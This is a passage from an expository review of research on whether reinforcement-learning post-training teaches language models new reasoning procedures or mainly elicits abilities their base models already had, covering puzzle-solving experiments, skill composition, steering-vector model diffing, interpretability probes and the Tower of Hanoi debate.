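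Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term from research on small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. On Manufactoria, even the score on the training puzzles stayed near zero until the rise, so the resemblance is mainly in the shape of the curve. The score could also jump without a sudden discovery. One wrong path makes a whole program fail, so the pass rate can stay near zero while each choice becomes steadily more reliable, as in the earlier example of 100 choices.

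Nemotron-14B, from a different model family, showed the same long plateau and sudden rise on HAS. Qwen also showed both on the REGEX puzzle family, where the tape has to match a pattern such as one or more repeats of blue, red, blue.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. When the team trained Qwen first on very simple puzzles, then on REGEX, and then on HAS, the model solved nearly all of HAS. They also tried replacing REGEX with COMPR, a family in which the colours stand for binary digits and the factory has to check whether a number is large enough. COMPR is about as hard as REGEX, but after the model practised on it, its score on HAS stayed low. The model evidently benefited from practice in matching patterns, since general experience with the language was not enough.

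### What the starting model lacked

The paper prints one attempt from before training and one from after, both for the run B R R R. In both, the model plans a machine that keeps track of how much of the run has appeared. The two programs differ in what they do when the next colour does not fit:

| Seen so far | Next colour | Program before training | Program after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Reject | Keep looking |
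| B | B | Reject | Stay at "B" |
| B R | B | Reject | Return to "B" |
| B R R | B | Reject | Return to "B" |

The first program could accept only tapes that begin with B R R R, but the untrained model wrote that it would accept B B R R R, so the model also made a mistake in tracing its own program. As printed, the program omits the machine type that the language requires before each label. Some of the 12,800 failures may therefore be due to the model's trouble with an unfamiliar language.

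In this example, the starting model already had the main idea but lacked a rule for mismatches. The general rule is less obvious than it looks in the table. Suppose the run is B R B B and the tape has shown B R B followed by R. The machine must return to the point where it has seen B R, because those two colours could begin a new match. A model that solves 100 unseen puzzles has probably learned a general way to work out such cases, rather than just memorizing a template.

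Training failed on a family called PREPEND, where the factory has to put given colours at the front of the tape although painters write only at the end. In one solution, the factory paints a yellow marker at the end, followed by the new colours. It then moves colours from front to back until the marker reaches the front, and removes the marker. A single read through the tape is not enough, so the plan that Qwen already had for HAS would not have worked. Partial credit raised the test-case score a little, but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

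Several caveats apply to calling the HAS result the discovery of an algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model. Partial credit and related puzzles gave the model guidance that ordinary RLVR lacks, although neither showed it a solution to a HAS puzzle, as distillation would have done. The model also wrote a program for the checker to run, rather than running the matching algorithm in its own reasoning chain. The model itself learned a procedure for filling in the paths.

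By the definition used here, that counts as a new procedure if 128 attempts is enough of a test. But 128 is fairly few, since the starting model for ProRL solved many more graph puzzles in 4,096 attempts than in 256.

### Bouncing balls

For their transfer tests, Sun and colleagues used a different set of problems, BouncingSim, in which the model must write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 simple scenes, 1,000 for each of six features such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. The model could already solve some of the scenes, so they used pass/fail rewards from the start. The success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200.

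They then tested the model on three kinds of new scenes: harder versions of the training scenes, scenes that combined features it had practised separately, and scenes meant to need a different approach.

| Test scenes | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | Under 10% |
| Two features combined | 60–70% |
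| Different approach needed | Near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined scenes, such as a moving container with gravity. The last row covers scenes in which the motion repeats exactly. For example, the container may turn just enough between bounces that the ball keeps bouncing back and forth in the same pattern. A complete collision simulator should in principle handle these scenes too, so the failure may mean both that the model missed a mathematical shortcut and that the learned programs were less general than the other scores suggest.

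*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark with the same three kinds of test, found much weaker transfer to combined skills. After training, models often solved more than 69% of problems that used one skill but almost always failed problems that needed two together. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge ready-made parts. It may also help that a computer runs the finished program, so the model does not have to keep track of a long series of intermediate results in its own text.

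### Practising parts and practising combinations

The moves in a HAS solution may already have been familiar to the model. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL can teach a model to combine familiar moves in ways it could not before, using invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training. RL on problems that combined functions then taught it to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in training. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

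What the model learned depended on what it practised during RL. In their blog post, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model good at those functions but left it unable to combine them.

A later study found the same asymmetry in more familiar algorithms. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describe each task as a graph in which every point is one use of a skill and every link passes a result to a later step. They distinguish three levels:

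- The model repeats one skill, for example inserting numbers into a list one after another.
- It switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting.
- It works on separate branches and later merges their results.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on whole sequences, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested both at lengths up to 30. Training on single operations gave only marginal gains on sequences of one skill and little or no gain once the skills alternated. On branching tasks, that copy's accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer, though it performed the single operations nearly perfectly. Training on sequences improved accuracy on both kinds of task, but accuracy on long branching problems still fell sharply.

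A model that scores perfectly on single operations can still fail on tasks that combine them, partly because errors accumulate over a long sequence. A list that has been through 20 insertions and deletions may also look unlike anything in the single-operation problems, so the model may make mistakes on it more often. On branching tasks, several operations can be ready to run at once, which never happens in single-operation practice, and at a merge the model has to find and combine results from earlier branches.

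*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to linked problems with checkable answers. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems when its RL training had included chains of two, and 40.3% when it had not. The corresponding scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 78.4% and 58.5%.

These gains are good evidence that models can learn to combine skills more reliably, but a model that already succeeds 40% of the time without the special practice can clearly combine them. The same problem affects *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which describes RL as a "synthesizer" of new skills. The paper's questions about invented people required a model to combine facts from its training with facts in the prompt. RL helped greatly when the model had first learned to use each kind of fact separately, and hardly at all when it had started by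 imitating answers to the combined questions. But before RL, a model that had learned only the separate skills already answered 28% of questions with unfamiliar combinations of relations.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. They left out every puzzle whose solution has the form A / B + C or extends it to four numbers. After training, the model could solve these puzzles too. The starting model could already write expressions of these forms, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore taught the model when to use a form it could already write. Whether this is elicitation depends on whether choosing the right form counts as part of the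 procedure, and that choice is most of the difficulty in Countdown.

### When familiar moves make a new procedure

The cleanest evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which studies a network pretrained only on text the researchers generated. The network learned rules for replacing groups of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". Pretraining showed only single replacements. In RL, the network had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every replacement on the harder problems.

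At first, RL made the single replacements more reliable. Later, the network began to merge them. It could turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate string "bc", or make two independent replacements at once. Merged replacements became common after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single ones by about step 12,500. The network reused the same merged replacements on later problems, so they were not just lucky guesses.

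Before RL, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the network could have learned to reach the correct letter through invalid replacements. A network trained to imitate its own successful attempts did make many invalid replacements, because it copied the bad steps in those attempts along with the good ones. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

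Similarly, after RL on simplifying logic circuits, the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B found, in 16 attempts, valid shortened solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. It applied the shortcuts to new variable names and to one type of simplification that training had never required.

This meets the definition of a new procedure at a stricter threshold than HAS does, and for the small network we also know that the merged steps were absent from pretraining. But each merged step shortens a derivation the network had already learned. The network now does in one written step what used to take two, so part of the procedure has moved from the text into the forward pass.

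In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similar experiment and found no new methods. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They then used RL to train each copy on longer puzzles, where either the result or the starting number was unknown. The model taught both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. The models taught only one levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards), and neither learned the other method even though it would have earned more reward.

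The RL runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a longer run might have ended differently. Merged replacements appeared and the second method did not, plausibly because a network that merges just two replacements saves a few tokens and may already solve one more problem, whereas a solution that goes half forwards and half backwards probably earns no reward.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a theorem about tasks like the cup puzzle. The theorem concerns a one-layer network that can already carry out each step but has to learn to chain the steps together. With only pass/fail rewards, a long chain gives a nearly random network almost no signal. If the training problems also include shorter chains, the network learns those first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when the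 gaps in length are small, but large gaps produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. In the paper's multiplication experiments, models also progressed steadily when the training problems covered a smooth range of lengths, but when lengths were missing, they sometimes never improved on the harder problems.

Partial credit and REGEX may have filled such a gap for HAS. For PREPEND, a program that moves the tape around without a marker can't reliably stop at the right point, so partial credit may not have led the model gradually to a correct program.

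## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

When training raises a model's scores on new puzzles, the gain could come from new components inside the network or from better use of old ones. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate these possibilities by rebuilding reasoning models from their base models. They added a few directions to a base model's internal activations and used the reasoning model to decide when each one applied. On average, this recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage over its base model for models trained by RL, and about 11% for distilled models.

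The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They call the method constructive model diffing because it builds the difference between two models out of interpretable parts.

### Sorting sentences into behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues started by having reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. The responses contained about 430,000 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer (the lists of numbers the network computes there) over the sentence's tokens.

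Venhoff and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of numbers as a sum of only a few of them. Sparse autoencoders usually learn thousands of features, but the researchers allowed only 5 to 50, with at most three active in any sentence, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of sentence. The versions they used in the end had 5 to 15.

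A language model read example sentences for each feature and gave it a name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations". As a check, a person labelled the 15 features of one model without seeing the language model's names. Eight labels matched those names and six matched in part. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from five random starting points, 93% of the features matched from one run to another.

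The features are stable, but their names may still be too strong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other selection methods would associate with reasoning. Depending on the model and data, 45% to 90% of them became active when the researchers inserted a few typical tokens into text that contained no reasoning. A feature that seems to represent checking might therefore respond partly to words such as "wait". Venhoff and colleagues rely less on the names than most studies do, because they also test whether they can induce each behaviour.

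### One steering vector for each behaviour

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to make some behaviour more likely. Venhoff and colleagues trained one for each behaviour:

1. The reasoning model writes solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science.
2. The base model reads these solutions. The researchers mark every place where its preferred next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote.
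3. At each marked place, they run the reasoning model's activations through the autoencoder and note the most active behaviour.
4. They adjust the vector for that behaviour so that the base model becomes more likely to write the reasoning model's token. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply the vector.

The base model's own weights never change, and the vectors enter at a single layer, a little over a third of the way up.

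On a new problem, both models process the same text as it grows. When they predict the same next token, the software appends it to the text. When their predictions differ, the software uses the reasoning model's activations to select a behaviour and adds the matching vector to the base model, which then generates the token. Venhoff and colleagues call this combination the hybrid model.

One example problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, gets this wrong. The hybrid first arrives at 1, then writes that this seems too low. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, confirms that these values meet the conditions at the ends and middle of the interval, and gives the correct answer, 17. The software steered about 12% of the hybrid's tokens.

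### Results for nine pairs of models

The main measure is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrid recovered 26.0 of 27.7 points, or about 94%. These are the results for all nine pairs, where a negative figure means that steering made the base model worse:

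| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
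| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

The 11% average for distilled models matches these figures only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four models trained purely by distillation average about 8%.

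The fairest comparison is between the three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. All three scored between 95% and 99% on MATH500, so they outscored the base model by similar margins. Steering the base model raised its score by 20.7 points when the target was the RL-trained model and by 5.4 points when it was either of the other two.

Venhoff and colleagues also replaced parts of the method with random substitutes for two of the RL pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for these pairs. Using the right vectors but choosing the behaviour at random recovered 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random moments brought no gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and recovered 28% for the largest one. So the vectors, the choice among them and the timing all contribute.

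The 76% average for RL depends heavily on the two smallest models, which gained much less from RL. On the two sets of competition problems, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only about 10 points from RL, and the hybrid recovered nearly all of them. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models gained 22 to 35 points, and the hybrid recovered 49% to 60%. So about half of the larger models' gains on harder problems are still unexplained, and a new mechanism would be most likely to matter on those problems. All the models also had to finish within 2,048 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use on difficult problems.

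### What the reasoning model still contributes

The reasoning model processes the hybrid's text at every token. It indicates where the base model is about to diverge from it, and its activations select the behaviour. The experiment therefore tests whether the base model can carry out the behaviours, but provides little evidence about how the reasoning model detects when they are needed. Suppose RL had built a component that detects a forgotten carry. The reasoning model's activations would shift towards checking, the software would add the checking vector, and the base model would redo the sum. The hybrid would then recover the reasoning model's gain, even though that gain came from a new internal mechanism.

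The vectors also come from the reasoning model's tokens, so they may push the base model towards particular words as well as kinds of step. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors, applied occasionally, contain too little information to produce correct answers. However, thirty choices among ten behaviours can convey up to 100 bits (3.3 per choice), and an AIME answer takes only 10, so the amount of information doesn't rule this out. But the same vectors are used for every problem, so it is hard to see how they could spell out a particular answer. More likely, they guide what the model does next.

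RL changes few of a model's choices, which makes the small share of steered tokens less surprising. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different RL recipes. The trained version gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original at more than 83% of positions for one recipe and 98% for the other.

The team then had the base model solve AIME 2024 problems, but replaced its token with the RL model's choice wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. For the weaker recipe, changing about 38 tokens per solution was enough to raise accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%, the RL model's level. For the stronger recipe, changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8% of the text, raised accuracy to over 44%. In the reverse direction, replacing about 29 of the weaker recipe's RL model's tokens with the base model's choices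 lowered accuracy from 25.5% to the base model's level.

Where the models differed strongly, the RL model's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. This looks like elicitation at the level of single tokens, but it may not be elicitation over a whole solution. As with the 100 choices in the earlier example, 280 familiar choices in a row can produce a method that the base model would almost never follow by chance.

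The recovered share also needs careful reading because the models received different prompts. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, whereas the base and hybrid models received only the question. Some of the gap may therefore reflect abilities that a better prompt would have brought out. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026), adding worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the RL version without examples. On MATH-500, the examples helped much less, raising the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

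RL could teach a model a new algorithm even if it taught only when to use existing behaviours. Breadth-first and depth-first search both visit a point, add its neighbours to a list and pick the next point from the list. They differ only in a rule about whether to pick the oldest or the newest entry. Researchers would have to sample the base model many times to find out whether RL had taught such a rule, checking whether the base model ever orders its steps in the same way as the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues did not do this, so their results are better evidence about new internal mechanisms than about new procedures.

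### Whether distillation installs new behaviours

Low recovery for distilled models has at least two explanations, both of which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The models may have learned behaviours that their base models lacked, or a handful of vectors may reproduce poorly what they learned. As evidence for the first explanation, they point out that recovery rises with the size of the base model, as it would if larger base models already had more of the teacher's behaviours.

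Differences in style could produce similar results, because a distilled model imitates the way DeepSeek-R1 writes as well as the way it solves problems. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to a behaviour named "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", while under 1% went to calculation. The vectors seem to have steered mostly toward R1's way of talking about a problem. The Qwen team also found that training by imitation changes the probabilities at many more positions than RL does, so a few vectors have more changes to reproduce.

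Yue and colleagues provide independent support for this conclusion. The distilled model they tested solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation probably adds abilities. These abilities may not require new components, because a student model could learn a procedure from its teacher and carry it out with the components it already had.

### Smaller operations in Phi-4

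In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for finer operations, such as adding up distances, than Venhoff and colleagues did. They studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and its reasoning version, Phi-4-Reasoning, on four kinds of task, including the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities).

The researchers sorted each token's activation at one layer into one of 50 clusters, then examined the text around the tokens in each cluster. One cluster appeared where the model moved on to the nearest city, a common rule of thumb for this problem. Another appeared where it checked or corrected its work. For each cluster, they averaged the output of 35 attention heads to get a steering vector, which they added to Phi-4's activations while it solved new problems.

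The vectors induced the expected behaviour. The nearest-city vector raised the share of routes built with that rule by 56%. A vector for proposing routes raised the number of distinct valid routes by 144%, and a vector for calculating distances made the first distance calculation appear 87% earlier. These are the largest effects across all the layers and strengths the researchers tried. The vectors were not very selective, since the nearest-city vector also doubled the number of words about checking.

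The two models used the operations differently. On the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4 either searched through the possible routes by brute force or guessed a route and stopped there. Phi-4-Reasoning's answers varied much less. It more often applied the nearest-city rule, checked its work, recalled the instructions and planned its final answer. When Lippl and colleagues took vectors from Phi-4's work on AIME problems and added them while it worked on the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4 proposed more routes and built more of them by the nearest-city rule, as Phi-4-Reasoning does.

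Phi-4 therefore already had these operations, and its reasoning version uses them in different proportions. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' account of RL, but Phi-4-Reasoning learned mainly by imitating chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, so on their account it should have acquired new behaviours. Lippl and colleagues may have missed some of these. They took the activations for clustering from Phi-4, so an operation that existed only in Phi-4-Reasoning might not have received a cluster. They also mainly measured how often a behaviour appears, rather than whether Phi-4 finds shorter routes.

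### Following features through training

Du and colleagues followed individual features through an RL run. Separate autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 before training doesn't correspond to feature 500 afterwards. The researchers therefore trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its later checkpoints, and applied it unchanged to all of them. It had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

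Across 600 training steps, about ten features accounted for most of the change, and the change was much larger near the output than in early layers. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps and the symbols that enclose formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The researchers added the strengthened features to the starting model as steering vectors, and its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. This looks like a full recovery of what RL had added. But the score counted a correct answer only if the model enclosed it in the required tags. The results changed when the grader accepted any format:

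| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Correct answer in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. RL had mostly trained the model to present answers it could already work out, and steering had the same effect. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics.

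Du and colleagues then found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after RL. To test whether the base model could already solve them, they sampled it 64 times on each problem. It was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, solved 60% of the problems within four attempts and solved all 29 within 64. This is clear evidence that RL elicited an existing ability on those problems. But they are school-level problems, and the base model already succeeded on nearly a quarter of single attempts, so they offered little room for a new procedure to appear.

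One result in the same study is harder to explain as elicitation by a simple push. The researchers identified a small set of features that seemed important for arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model.

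Du and colleagues suggest that the features are part of a computation the model has to sustain from step to step, and that no fixed direction can produce this computation. Such a computation could explain some of the gain that Venhoff and colleagues' vectors did not recover. It would not necessarily require a new component, since training might have taught the model to keep an existing computation going for longer.

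### Tic-tac-toe before and after RL

In tic-tac-toe, a program can calculate the best move for each of the 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can test a model's knowledge of a board exactly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026), Nagar and Tan used RL to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play. The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models that had to answer in the same format.

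Nagar and Tan then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations. The table gives their scores for the most accurate of the three models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Fact about the board | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 0.861 | 0.856 |
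| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.686 | 0.684 |

RL made none of these facts easier to read from the activations, but it changed how prominent they were. In a middle layer, the stage of the game became one of the main differences between activations, while whose turn it was became much less prominent. The trained model also made little use of symmetry. When a board was rotated or reflected, the model chose the corresponding move only slightly more than half the time.

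To find where the model determines its move, Nagar and Tan ran it on one board and overwrote its activations with those from another board that had a different best move. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 when they left the activations alone. Doing it at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. So the model did not compute its move from the middle-layer pattern that RL had visibly changed.

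Nagar and Tan conclude that the models came to rely more on information in the prompt and did not develop strategic concepts. The probes are limited evidence that no new concepts developed, because the researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that their measurements would miss a mechanism that operates only while the model writes its chain. Those are the most important activations to examine when testing a claim about reasoning chains. The probes also covered only concepts the researchers had chosen to test.

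### Frequent behaviours and useful ones

If training teaches a model when to use its behaviours, they should become more useful as well as more frequent. In August 2026, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared the two. They collected 15,282 chains from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including reasoning models and ordinary models from the same families. GPT-4o marked whether each chain contained any of nine behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated its lift:

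lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Self-correction, testing hypotheses and expressing uncertainty were much more common in reasoning models. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of their chains, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models, and the differences were similar for the other two behaviours. For language-only models, the lift was 12 points for self-correction, 1 point for testing hypotheses and −14 points for expressing uncertainty. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, about 80 points, but was no more common in reasoning models.

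These differences do not show what the behaviours cause, because models correct themselves and express doubt more often on hard problems, where they also fail more often. The 80-point lift is especially doubtful because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence was justified.

In a second comparison, Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing chains for the same problem. They sampled eight chains for each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the reasoning version, chains with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than chains without it. In the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference in the reasoning version.

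This fits the idea that reasoning models correct themselves at better moments or more competently. On MATH-500, reasoning models also reached the right answer in 40.8% of chains where GPT-4o had found a reasoning failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. This evidence is correlational, and it doesn't show whether reasoning models have better timing or are better at finding the mistake. But it does mean that counting words such as "wait" is a poor way to measure what models learned in training.

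### Attention heads that appear during training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for new components more directly. They gave each model pairs of solution openings, one in the style of a base model and one in the style of a reasoning model (for example, "Okay, so I have this problem"). They then estimated which connections inside the network mattered most to the difference in its output. The components joined by these connections form a circuit. They called an attention head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

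Training by imitation added many such heads to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end of training. RL added fewer heads, and many disappeared again as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that imitation adds new pathways while RL mostly adjusts existing ones, which is close to Venhoff and colleagues' view. But when they repeated the RL experiment with a small Llama model, many more heads appeared after step 500, and the pattern looked more like imitation. They suggest that Llama had more to learn because it started with weaker mathematical skills. If that is right, the effect of RL depends on the base model, and RL and imitation differ less sharply than the Qwen results suggest.

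Tests of whether the emergent heads matter gave mixed results. Disabling five to ten of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Disabling about ten heads that had appeared during imitation training brought Qwen2.5-Math's scores close to zero on many tests, but disabling heads for trivia questions had a similar effect in the small distilled model. Such a collapse may only mean that the network no longer functions normally.

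The design also makes it easy to mistake style for reasoning, because the two openings differ in wording as much as in method. Every emergent head already existed in the base model, but its connections scored too low there to enter the circuit. Such a head would count as a new internal mechanism only if, after training, it computed something that nothing in the base model did, and Park and colleagues did not establish what the emergent heads compute.

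## Tower of Hanoi: carrying out a known algorithm at length

The experiments described so far look for something that training may have added to a model. Researchers can also pick an algorithm that almost certainly appears in every strong model's pretraining text and measure how long a model can follow it without a mistake. The best-known study of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, and researchers have argued about its results since June 2025.

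The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it:

1. Move the top n − 1 discs to the middle peg.
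2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the other n − 1 discs on top of it.

Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

Each move is easy to work out, and the main difficulty is making a long series of moves without a mistake. When the number of a move is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, shows which disc moves. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Each disc always goes round the pegs in the same direction. A player can therefore work out any move from its number alone, whereas in the cup puzzle each order of the cups depends on all the earlier swaps.

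### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models from early 2025. They distrusted standard mathematics tests because the problems may have leaked into training data. For example, models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people did better on the 2025 test.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the model restacks blocks in a given order. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

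The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The results fell into three ranges of difficulty:

- On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better.
- On hard puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

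The reasoning models kept their lead in the middle range when the ordinary models had the same total number of tokens, which they could use for more attempts. On MATH500, giving both kinds of model the same number of tokens had made their scores roughly equal. When each step builds on the last, one long chain should work better than many short ones, so the lead could come from extra serial steps alone.

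On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts and almost never solved nine. The reasoning chains grew with the number of discs at first, then became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most were far below the token limit. They shortened most for OpenAI's o3-mini and less for Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive solution to the prompt. They expected this to help, because following an algorithm should take much less computation than finding one. But accuracy collapsed at about the same number of discs as before, and they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps.

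The models very likely knew the recursive solution, so the prompt may have given them no new information. The team answered this objection by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied there tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so it doesn't specify the next move and can take many more steps than the solution itself. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow a given series of steps.

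### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

A few days later, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design caused the collapse. Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment.

One argument is that some failures reflect output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 12 discs takes some 41,000 tokens and a list for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's team later removed the results for more than 12 discs. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well below the limit, and suggests that they cut their lists short without having to. In one replication, a model broke off its list with the explanation "to avoid making this too long".

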